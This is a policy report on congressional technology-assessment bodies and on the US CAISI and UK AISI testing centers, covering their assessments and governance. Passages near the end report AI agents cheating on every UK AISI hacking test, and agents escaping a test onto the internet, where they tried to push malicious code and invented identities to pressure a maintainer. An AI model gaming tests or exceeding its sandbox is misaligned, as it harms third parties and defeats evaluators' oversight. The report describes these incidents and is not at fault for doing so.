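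In the same year, the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), which studies how government works and is separate from the National Academies, published a review that Congress had requested on whether it needed a new agency for scientific advice. NAPA found that Congress's need for expertise was growing while its capacity shrank. Committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015. NAPA recommended a larger role for GAO, quicker answers from CRS, and a small office under a congressional science and technology adviser, who would help members find and use what the other agencies produced.

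NAPA did not evaluate reopening OTA. Michael McCord, a member of its panel, told the House that for 25 years Congress had chosen not to reopen the office, which made him doubt that support for a revived one would last. His political warning was sensible, but without an evaluation Congress had no answer on whether a separate agency would do the work better than GAO.

Support in Congress for bills to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) declined after 2019. That year, a bill to revive OTA under a new name had 51 cosponsors, including one Republican. By Duffany's count, the next two bills had 31 and then 11. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats again asked for $6 million for the office but did not get it.

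Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced the latest bill, H.R. 10946, on October 29, 2026 with three other Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California (Beyer, 2026, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*). It would turn OTA into a Congressional Office of Technology. The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*). It could take scientists and engineers on leave from universities, research groups or industry for up to a year.

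The two-week deadline seems meant to answer the old complaint that OTA's reports came too late. Two weeks would be long enough to answer some questions, such as what published tests show a new model can do, but too short for the consultation with opposing interests that made OTA's assessments hard to dismiss. Staff on one-year leave would also be gone before they could finish a study that took as long as most of OTA's did. And an AI expert on leave from a developer would be advising Congress about a company they had worked for and would probably work for again.

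The bill specifies no funding. By early November it had only been introduced, with about two months left in the session. If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### Two drafts in search of sponsors

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created, has written two bills to improve what already exists. The first, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*, would put STAA into law for ten years. The Comptroller General would appoint its director after consulting congressional committees. Any member of Congress could ask STAA for help, which would give it a wider group of users than OTA had. STAA would also get its own entry in GAO's budget request, so a cut aimed at the scientists would be easier to see.

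The draft would let any member of Congress ask STAA to examine a technology assessment that the president or an executive agency had sent to Congress. This could be especially useful for AI, because a senator who doubted the Commerce Department's assessment of a dangerous model could get a second opinion from outside the executive branch. But the draft does not give STAA any right to test a company's model, so STAA might have to judge the department's methods without repeating its tests.

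STAA's proposed budget looks small. According to NSCEB's fact sheet, the bill would appropriate $13.4 million a year, but the bill's text only authorizes that amount, so the appropriations committees would still decide each year whether to provide it. Even the full amount would be less than $134,000 for each of STAA's more than 100 employees, and it would have to cover salaries, equipment and outside experts.

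The second draft, NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*, would create the adviser position that NAPA recommended. Two committees would recommend three CRS employees and three STAA employees, and the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate would choose the adviser from those six. The deputy would come from the other agency. The office would answer members' questions, help committees hire experts and hold monthly briefings with contributions from technology leaders.

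An adviser under this plan would be less secure than OTA's director, who answered to an evenly split board. The Speaker and the president pro tempore normally come from their chamber's majority, and either chamber could remove the adviser by its own resolution. A party that won just one chamber could therefore dismiss an adviser whose findings it disliked. The briefings could also become another channel for industry lobbying, since the bill doesn't require anyone to present an opposing view.

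In July 2026, NSCEB's *Legislative Drafts* page called both texts "discussion drafts", and the commission was still asking for members of Congress to introduce them as bills.

### The European offices

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) started in 1989 with charitable money. Parliament took over the funding in 1993 and made the office permanent in 2001. A board of members from both chambers and outside scientists and engineers chooses its subjects. Its main product is the POSTnote, a briefing of about four pages that usually takes a few months to produce. Doctoral students on short fellowships write many POSTnotes, and outside experts review the drafts. The briefings summarize evidence and don't recommend policies. In January 2025 POST published two on AI in mental health care.

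Germany's Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag (TAB), founded in 1990, is closer to the American original. The Bundestag contracts the work out to a research institute in Karlsruhe for several years at a time. A parliamentary committee decides what TAB should study, members from each party group follow the projects, and the committee approves the reports. A full report can exceed 100 pages and take more than a year, and usually ends with options. TAB can also work quickly. Transformer credits TAB's existence for Germany having one of the first parliamentary studies of generative AI, about six months after ChatGPT's launch.

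| Body | Who asks | Who pays | Who signs off | How fast | Does it recommend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA (until 1995) | Mostly committee chairs | Congress | A board split equally between the parties | Usually 18 to 24 months | Officially only options |
| GAO's science office | Mostly committees | Congress, through GAO's budget | The Comptroller General | About a year for the 2002 pilot; Spotlights are quicker | Options |
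| National Academies | Congress or federal agencies | Usually an agency | The expert committee, after outside review | Often slower than OTA | Yes |
| POST | Its board | The UK Parliament | POST, after outside review | A few months | No |
| TAB | Committees and party groups | The Bundestag | A parliamentary committee | Often more than a year | Options |

POST has survived changes of governing party in 1997, 2010 and 2024, and TAB has survived four changes of chancellor. Their cross-party supervision and reluctance to recommend policies are not enough to explain this, because OTA had both and still closed.

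POST differs from OTA in ways that probably help it survive. Its short briefings are for every member, so, like CRS in Washington, it has many more regular users than OTA had. But TAB has survived with long reports written mainly for committees. POST is also small enough that closing it would save very little, but closing OTA saved very little too.

Differences between the legislatures may matter more. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that civil servants in the executive branch do more of the policy work in parliamentary systems, while Congress has to write the laws itself. A British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and its own scientific advisers, so a POSTnote is unlikely to defeat its plans. An advisory body makes more enemies when its findings can change a vote. OTA's reports on missile defense, for example, gave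 a Democratic House arguments against a Republican president's favorite program. German parties usually govern in coalitions, and an opposition party may soon share power with some of the parties now in government, so each has a reason to keep an adviser that the others trust.

A parliamentary system does not guarantee an office's survival, though. Denmark stopped funding its Board of Technology soon after a change of government in 2011, and the board carried on only as a private foundation. The Flemish parliament in Belgium closed its institute the following year. Comparing OTA only with POST and TAB therefore makes European offices look safer than they are. Congress could copy POST's short briefings and broad readership fairly cheaply, and GAO's Spotlights are already a step in that direction, but it can't copy a system in which the legislature leaves most of the policy work to the government.

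## Statistical studies of expert information in legislatures

Congress changed so much in 1995 that OTA's history alone cannot show how its closure affected the advice members received. Political scientists have tried to find out by counting witnesses, citations and votes, and some have run experiments with sitting legislators.

These studies measure three different outcomes: whether legislators receive advice, whether they believe it, and whether it changes their decisions. One does not guarantee the next. Suppose a testing center reports that a new AI model could help an amateur build a weapon, and three senators vote against restricting the model. One never saw the report. Another read it but thought the testers exaggerated. The third believed it but expected a foreign competitor to release a similar model within months. A researcher who looked only at their votes could not tell these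 senators apart, but the testing center would have to respond differently to each.

### Witnesses before and after OTA's closure

*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) uses records of 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018, at which 755,540 witnesses appeared. It classifies all but about 3% of the witnesses into 18 types by employer. A quarter came from federal agencies, about 9% from corporations, and about 8% from think tanks and universities combined.

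Losing OTA could plausibly have raised or lowered these numbers. Newt Gingrich thought members should talk to scientists themselves, so committees that lost OTA might have called more scientists to testify. But OTA's staff had helped committees find the right experts and make sense of their disagreements, and without that help committees might have called fewer.

To test this, Ban and colleagues compared two groups of House committees. The Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee relied heavily on OTA, with 55 requests for reports between 1990 and 1995. The others relied on it less, and the Small Business Committee requested only one report. The study used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the second group's change since 1987–88 from the first group's change over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that affected all the committees equally.

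In the two-year Congress that began in January 1995, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities fell by 4.6 percentage points in the two OTA-reliant committees relative to the others (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 6.0). The *Supporting Information for How Are Politicians Informed?* reports relative falls of 1.7 points in the next Congress (0.05 to 3.4) and 3.7 points in the one after that (1.7 to 5.7). These witnesses had averaged 7.3% of the total before 1995, so the estimated drops range from about 24% to more than half of that share.

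These estimates measure the effect of the closure only if the two groups of committees would otherwise have changed in parallel. The gap between them barely changed before 1995, which is reassuring. But the interval for 1991–92 runs from −3.5 to 4.3 points, so an earlier shift nearly as large as the one in 1995 is possible.

A bigger problem is that the new majority also cut the staff of every committee the year OTA closed. Ban and colleagues suggest that this left the OTA-reliant committees unable to fill the gap, but the cuts could also have caused part of the drop directly, because technical witnesses take more work to find and prepare. New Republican chairs may also have wanted to hear from different people about science and energy. The timing also suggests that the closure was not the only cause, since the largest drop came in the Congress that began in January 1995, but OTA stayed open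 until the end of that September. Because the affected group has only two committees, one unusual chair could account for much of the result, and standard confidence intervals tend to be too narrow with so few committees.

The study is therefore fairly good evidence against Gingrich's expectation, since the committees that had used OTA most did not make up for its loss by inviting more researchers. It is weaker evidence of how much OTA's closure contributed to the decline. It also measures only the first of the three outcomes, and only where it occurs in public. A committee's staff might have telephoned physicists without inviting them to testify, and a chair might invite a professor whose testimony supports a bill the chair has already written.

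In the same data, researchers' share of witnesses was 1.9 percentage points lower at hearings on a specific bill than at other hearings, while the share from trade associations and membership groups was higher. Committees seem to look for analysis before there is a bill and for allies once there is one. When the president's party did not control the House, the share of witnesses from federal agencies was 2.6 points lower, against an average of about 35% in the House hearings analyzed. The difference was concentrated in subjects that the president had emphasized in State of the Union speeches. If AI is one of those subjects, an opposition House might call on the Commerce Department's testers less often because they work for the president's administration, however good their tests are.

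### Which research each party cites

*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examines citations of scientific papers in 49,345 congressional committee documents and 191,118 publications from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. The share of documents citing at least one paper rose from under 20% in 1995 to over 35% in 2020.

Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones. Which committees each party ran does not fully explain the committee gap, because when the same committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it averaged 196 more citations in the following Congress.

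The parties also cited different papers. Only 5% to 6% of the papers were cited by both sides, about half of what Furnas and colleagues would expect if party made no difference. They give the example of two think-tank reports on the minimum wage. The left-leaning Urban Institute mostly cited research on who gains from a higher minimum, and the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute mostly cited research on lost jobs. Of the 62 papers they cited between them, only one appeared in both reports. Each report could be accurate about every paper it cited and still give a legislator only part of the evidence. OTA's advisory panels, with members from opposing sides, were supposed to prevent this.

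A citation shows only that somebody found a paper and thought it worth mentioning, not that a legislator read it, believed it or acted on it. Many of the committee documents are hearing transcripts that include witnesses' prepared statements, so the person citing the research is often a witness rather than a member of Congress. A party could also rely on other evidence, such as data from regulators or businesses. Furnas and colleagues checked whether Republicans called more witnesses who work outside research and found no sign of it, but they describe that analysis as preliminary. Scientists are also mostly Democrats, and may choose subjects that give Democrats more to cite.

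A count of scientific papers would also miss most of the evidence in companies' own safety reports and testing centers' publications, where much of the important evidence about AI models appears.

In a follow-up, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) looked at the papers that both sides cite. These made up 6.7% of the total, against an expected 14.1%. Computer science had only 20% to 25% of the shared citations that chance would produce, while economics had about half. Papers cited by both sides tended to be older, more cited by other scientists and less likely to be preprints, which researchers post before peer review. This is discouraging for AI, because researchers in the field publish many results as preprints and a finding may be out of date before it has had time to build a reputation. But the study is correlational,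 so it can't show whether age and peer review lead both parties to accept a paper.

The policy area also matters. Furnas noted in Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan-cited science is rarely used by policymakers* that the parties want different things from tax policy but cite some of the same economists. People can therefore disagree about goals and still use some of the same evidence.

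### Trust in scientists

Furnas and colleagues also measured trust in scientists more directly, by surveying about 3,500 people who work in or around government, including congressional staff, officials, lobbyists, political journalists and judges. Among these insiders, 96% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans trusted scientists at least partially to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, while 44% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans trusted them completely. In both parties, the insiders trusted scientists more than ordinary voters did.

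The divide extended to respected institutions. About 61% of the Democrats rated the National Academies "very trustworthy" on public policy, compared with 23% of the Republicans. A report from the Academies would therefore start at a disadvantage among Republicans, regardless of its contents.

The survey asked about scientists in general, and trust in AI experts may follow a different pattern. A Republican who distrusts university scientists might have more confidence in engineers at a company, or in government testers who serve a Republican president, and a Democrat might feel the reverse. An advisory body could test this by showing people of both parties the same test result and varying only the name of the organization that produced it. Trusting scientists in general also doesn't guarantee believing a particular finding, much less basing a decision on it. Most Republicans in the survey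 trusted scientists at least partially, so a body that wants both parties to believe it would have some existing trust to build on.

### Experiments on briefing legislators

Counts and surveys cannot easily show whether advice changes decisions, because legislators choose which advice to seek. A member who asks for research on a bill may already like the bill. The political scientist Adam Zelizer avoided this problem by randomly assigning which information each legislator received.

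In 2015 a researcher worked as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus of a Southern state legislature. He prepared research on 16 bills about veterans and briefed about 75 legislators, each on four bills chosen at random. In Grossmann's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), the researcher describes the treatment as a one-page report and about 15 minutes of conversation. One report covered a bill that would have stopped military training courses from using up students' scholarships, and it set out the problem, the proposed change and the cost.

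*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) found that legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had been briefed on and 8.1% of those they had not, which it reports as a 60% increase. This is about one extra cosponsor for every 20 times a bill was explained to a legislator.

This experiment measures a decision, although one with fairly low stakes, since a legislator can cosponsor a bill that never comes to a vote. Zelizer made sure that legislators received the information by meeting nearly all of them in person, but he did not measure whether they believed it. His briefing on one bill pointed out a drafting error, and the legislators he briefed were less likely to cosponsor that bill or vote for it. This suggests that they responded to what he told them and not just to a friendly visit, although it was only one bill and he singled it out afterwards.

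The briefings mainly influenced legislators who often cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor, and had little effect on those who rarely did. Good information can push legislators further apart, because it gives likely supporters a reason to act without persuading doubters. An AI body that briefs a whole committee on the risks of a new model should not assume that the briefing will bring members closer to agreement.

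In a follow-up study in 2016, Zelizer compared briefings from caucus staff with those from an interest-group advocate. Support was 16.7 points higher with staff briefings in a simple comparison, according to his *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (2018). After he adjusted for differences among bills and legislators, the figure fell to 4.4 points (standard error 3.7). The adjusted figure for the advocate was 0.7 points (standard error 3.6). These estimates are too imprecise to show that the staff briefings worked better than the advocate's, or even that they worked at all.

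*Limits of Lobbying* adds evidence on this question from four experiments in two states between 2016 and 2018. A nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than a citizen advocate or professional lobbyists did, which is encouraging for an advisory body. But one of the four experiments took place in a southeastern state in 2016, so it may share data with Zelizer's.

### How information spreads between colleagues

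Most legislators in the statehouse Zelizer studied shared a suite with one or two others. Because he chose at random whom to brief, some legislators had not been briefed on a bill but had an officemate who had. *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* combines his two experiments, with over 2,000 observations, to test whether the briefings also affected these legislators.

According to Zelizer's *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (2019), his briefings also influenced the officemates of the legislators he briefed, and the effect on them was about 80% as large. He gave the briefings between the fifth and eighth weeks of a session of about fourteen weeks. Support among the briefed legislators began to rise around week eight or nine, but their officemates followed only in week ten or even twelve. He could not tell whether the officemates had discussed the bill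 or just noticed a friend's name on it. In the Fable 5 dispute, the government acted three days after the model's release, which would have left almost no time for this kind of influence.

The officemates had mostly chosen each other, and they tended to belong to the same party. The bills were also popular and obscure. Zelizer told Grossmann that he would expect much less spillover on contested or prominent issues, where legislators already know more. Some AI questions, such as how a testing center should report its results, are still obscure enough to resemble the veterans' bills he studied. A pause in AI training is too prominent to resemble them, and well-funded companies would be briefing the same legislators.

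Fong, in *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress*, looked for the same process in the U.S. Congress, where he could not run a randomized experiment. He used 289 cases between 1979 and 2015 in which a member joined a committee partway through a session, usually because somebody had died, resigned or moved to another committee. Joining would teach the member about the committee's subjects, while the rest of Congress stayed much the same. Fong checked whether colleagues who had often cosponsored that member's bills began to vote with the member more on those subjects. He compared each pair of member and colleague with a similar pair in which neither had joined the committee.

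Agreement rose from an average of 73.5% by 2.9 percentage points, or about four votes per Congress. The increase was 4.5 points when the two members belonged to different parties, but only 1.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero, when they belonged to the same party. Fong argues that a colleague from one's own party usually recommends what the party leaders already want, so the advice changes nothing, while a trusted expert from the other party is more likely to say something new.

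Fong estimated from this that colleagues' cues account for 18.4% of all votes in Congress, with a confidence interval from 5.4% to 31.5%. This total is less certain than the 2.9-point figure because he multiplied four votes by the roughly 46 sources of cues an average member has, which counts a vote twice if two colleagues on the same committee would each have changed it. He argues, however, that the true figure could be higher, because members who have served on a committee for years should know more than newcomers.

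Fong's data record legislators' decisions, but not the advice or beliefs behind them. Joining a committee also gives a member favors to trade, and some colleagues may have followed the member's lead for that reason. Still, his results are consistent with Zelizer's, and together they suggest that an advisory body does not have to persuade every legislator itself. It might do better to spend several hours with one respected committee member from each party than to send a summary to all 535 members of Congress. Neither Zelizer nor Fong compared these two strategies, but a legislative office could compare them fairly cheaply by randomly choosing which members get the longer briefing.

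## Government AI testing centers in the United States and the United Kingdom

Testing what AI models can do is mainly the job of two small centers, CAISI in the American government and UK AISI in the British government. Both started out as "AI Safety Institutes", and they have published assessments together. Neither can order a company to do anything, so both need companies' cooperation to test unreleased models. The British center has several times as much money, publishes much more about American models, and seems to have more influence over its own government.

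### Three names for the American center

A 2023 executive order by President Biden led to the creation of the US AI Safety Institute. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and standards and does not regulate AI companies. In late 2024, the institute worked with UK AISI to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Reports on both tests appear in the UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*.

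In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). A few days earlier he had said that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but that "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The center also had to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", which made it partly an advocate for the industry whose products it tested.

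The US center took its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists much the same tasks as the center had in 2025, so this change probably matters less than the previous one. Dropping the word "safety" is weak evidence about a center's independence, because UK AISI dropped it too.

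### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the center, but he lasted only four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction. The Washington Post gave a different account, repeated by MeriTalk, that the White House had Burns removed once it realized he had worked for Anthropic. The Post's version is more plausible. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", and the people who hired Burns would have known his work history.

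A director who used to work for a developer has a conflict of interest, but most people who understand advanced models have worked for one, including the center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who came from OpenAI. A written rule could have kept Burns out of any decision about Anthropic's models and applied equally to people from other companies. Removing him after four days showed other candidates that they could lose the job because of their employment history if the White House fell out with a former employer.

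His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned on July 20, after about three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman became acting head of the center, which he also continued to oversee as NIST's director (Mitchell 2026, *SCOOP*). The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks (Morris, *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*), but the job was still open in November. OTA's directors could also lose their jobs early, but only if a board with equal numbers from each party decided to remove them.

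### The halt to published assessments

In early May 2026 the center was expanding its testing agreements with companies. Fall called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding advanced AI, in a statement quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and did not explain why.

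On June 2, Trump signed the executive order that set up voluntary government access to models before release and gave much of the testing to other agencies. According to a letter from Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, the order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers.

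A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order (summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The center would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work the center was already doing.

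There is a reasonable security case for publishing less. The instruction came amid fears that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Attackers could learn from a detailed report which model to use for which kind of attack, and which safeguards are weak. The NSA may also know of software flaws that nobody else has found. A test built on those flaws could be more realistic than any public one, but publishing it would reveal the flaws.

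These reasons justify leaving some things out of a report, but not stopping every report. Budd supported the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise, but he asked officials to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help researchers and help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. His letter shows that the president's opponents were not the only people who wanted the tests published.

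The center continued to publish assessments of Chinese models, at least for a while. On July 17 it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Six days later it published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of another Chinese model with its British counterpart. The two centers reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Company security staff can use these findings, which include no instructions for attackers.

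The public got no report on American models comparable to the one on Kimi K3, so Americans could read their government's findings about China's products but not about the ones most of them use. Officials might reply that Kimi K3 was a special case because its maker was about to let anyone download it, and attackers could soon find out for themselves what it could do. But attackers can also pay to use many American models. The lack of public reports on American models was less of a change than it may seem, since the assessments devoted to them in NIST's list of the center's work up to May 2026 date from 2024, before the center became CAISI.

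In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to an Associated Press article carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center still publishes methods, so the article's November 8 description of it as no longer publishing its research is too broad. On November 24 the center released a draft on measuring "uplift", which is how much more people can do with an AI system than without it. NIST is accepting comments on the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), until February 22, 2027. The center has also published practices for handling incidents during training and testing.

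The uplift draft addresses the kind of comparison that Anthropic and the government argued about in the Fable 5 dispute. Agreeing on a method before the next dispute could prevent part of the argument. Outsiders can judge from a published method whether a test is well designed, but they need the results to know how a particular model did.

### Reporting to the White House

The Associated Press also reported in November that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Its sources were two anonymous former government officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

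Some people thought the arrangement could help the center. It has had trouble getting attention inside the government, and Morris noted that it was not among the agencies listed for "Gold Eagle", a White House clearinghouse that coordinates security reviews and manages access to some advanced models. If the president's staff saw the center's results directly, they would be more likely to use them, and perhaps to ask Congress for more money. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the center would gain relevance.

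Critics feared that the White House would politicize the center's work and that officials would change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Bimber's theory partly supports this fear, since it predicts that experts who answer only to a president will tend to be loyal. The informality also makes interference harder to detect. If a written rule lets a White House office review drafts, Congress can ask what the office changed, but a telephone call suggesting that a paragraph is too alarming is much harder to discover.

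There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. But the center no longer publishes assessments of American models, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone did.

### What the center found about DeepSeek V4 Pro

The center's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1, 2026, is a good example of its work. V4 Pro, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, so the center didn't need the company's permission to test it. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the testers used the settings DeepSeek recommended and reproduced one of the company's published scores to make sure they were running the model properly.

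They gave the model nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the nine were not public. Questions on the internet can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well because it has seen the answers. Six of the results, with two American models for comparison, were:

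| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
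| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

To combine the scores, the center adapted item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of different difficulty. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. The center estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results, and put ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

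The center concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures made it look about as good as models only two months old.

The size of the gap depends partly on how the center weighted the nine benchmarks. It weighted each field equally, and each benchmark equally within its field. Hacking and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each, so each of those benchmarks made up a fifth of the total, and PortBench made up another tenth. These three benchmarks together had half the weight, and they were the ones on which DeepSeek's model did worst compared with GPT-5.5. The hacking score was also an estimate from a sample of the tasks.

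This doesn't mean that the center rigged the result. It had committed to the benchmarks in advance, and there are good reasons to give private tests a lot of weight. It also reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which a report written to discourage people from buying Chinese models would probably have left out. The center later acknowledged China's progress in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), where it judged that model similar to an American one released only six months earlier and potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models.

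Foreign readers may still doubt the center's results, because the US government wants American AI to beat Chinese AI. The center's official tasks include assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. In February, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) stated that the center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" when working with other countries' testers. Suppose a Brazilian official is choosing between V4 Pro, a cheap Chinese model, and an expensive American one. She can download V4 Pro and repeat the public tests, but it did nearly as well as the American models on all of those except the hacking challenges. It did much worse on PortBench, which is kept secret to make cheating harder, so she can't check that result herself and has to trust a government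 that would prefer her to buy the American model.

A second tester can help with this. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the institute's own hacking tests on the same model, V4 Pro. The model matched a leading model released five months before it on short tasks, but did worse than a model seven months older on a long simulated attack. The British tests covered only hacking, so they can't confirm the eight-month figure, but they also found that V4 Pro was well behind. The two testers agreed more closely on GLM-5.2. The American center placed its hacking ability level with Opus 4.6, as did UK AISI's short tasks, though UK AISI's simulated attacks gave a lower result.

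The Brazilian official might not find this fully convincing either, since Britain is a close American ally. A similar result from Kenya or Singapore, which both belong to the same ten-member testing network, would probably persuade her more.

### How the British center works

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). It therefore answers to ministers, like its American counterpart, and it isn't a regulator. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft work with it by agreement.

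Companies benefit from cooperating. The AI Security Institute's specialists look for ways around a model's safeguards and help the developer fix the weaknesses they find, according to the institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes its partnerships with both centers as a way to strengthen safeguards and make evaluations more reliable. Governments learn what the models can do, often before the public does. But any company can stop cooperating, and the US government can pressure companies, as it did in September 2026 when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British.

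UK AISI might go easy on companies to keep its access, though its publications give some evidence against this. In September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked other people's software without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In December it published new results on OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off. Those results would have been difficult to get without OpenAI's help, so the September report had evidently not ended the relationship. However, outsiders can't see what the institute may have left out or softened to keep companies cooperating.

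It has also published findings that reflect badly on its own work. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability, which makes the scores harder to interpret. On July 28, its staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems. AI agents in a hacking test had gone onto the live internet and acted against real people and organizations. This happened in 10 of 122 runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Agents tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and made up online identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it.

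UK AISI announced the incident in early August in its *Incident Report* and released a 35-page technical report. The law firm Pinsent Masons summarized the institute's account of what may have contributed. The institute had deliberately switched off some safeguards and given the agents internet access, and it had not explicitly told them what they must not do online. In October it published an update on its security changes and a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. The incident raises serious doubts about the institute's competence, because it exposed strangers to the danger it was studying. But the institute described its mistakes, so other testers can avoid them.

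### A test result with a known error

On December 1, 2026, UK AISI reported results from testing OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, which is a simulated computer network for practicing attacks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, a model had for the first time completed an easier range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy had stronger security, and its builders had not deliberately left any way in. The institute built its recent ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency.

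GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But the safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup had given the model a head start.

UK AISI disclosed the mistake along with the result, so readers can adjust for it. The 12 out of 12 result doesn't establish the success rate on a network without the mistake, because nobody knows how many runs would have failed there. The comparison between models is more robust, because if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and still never got in, the newer models are much better at this task. The test also doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released version to break into a real company, since the released version has safeguards and many companies have staff watching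 for intruders.

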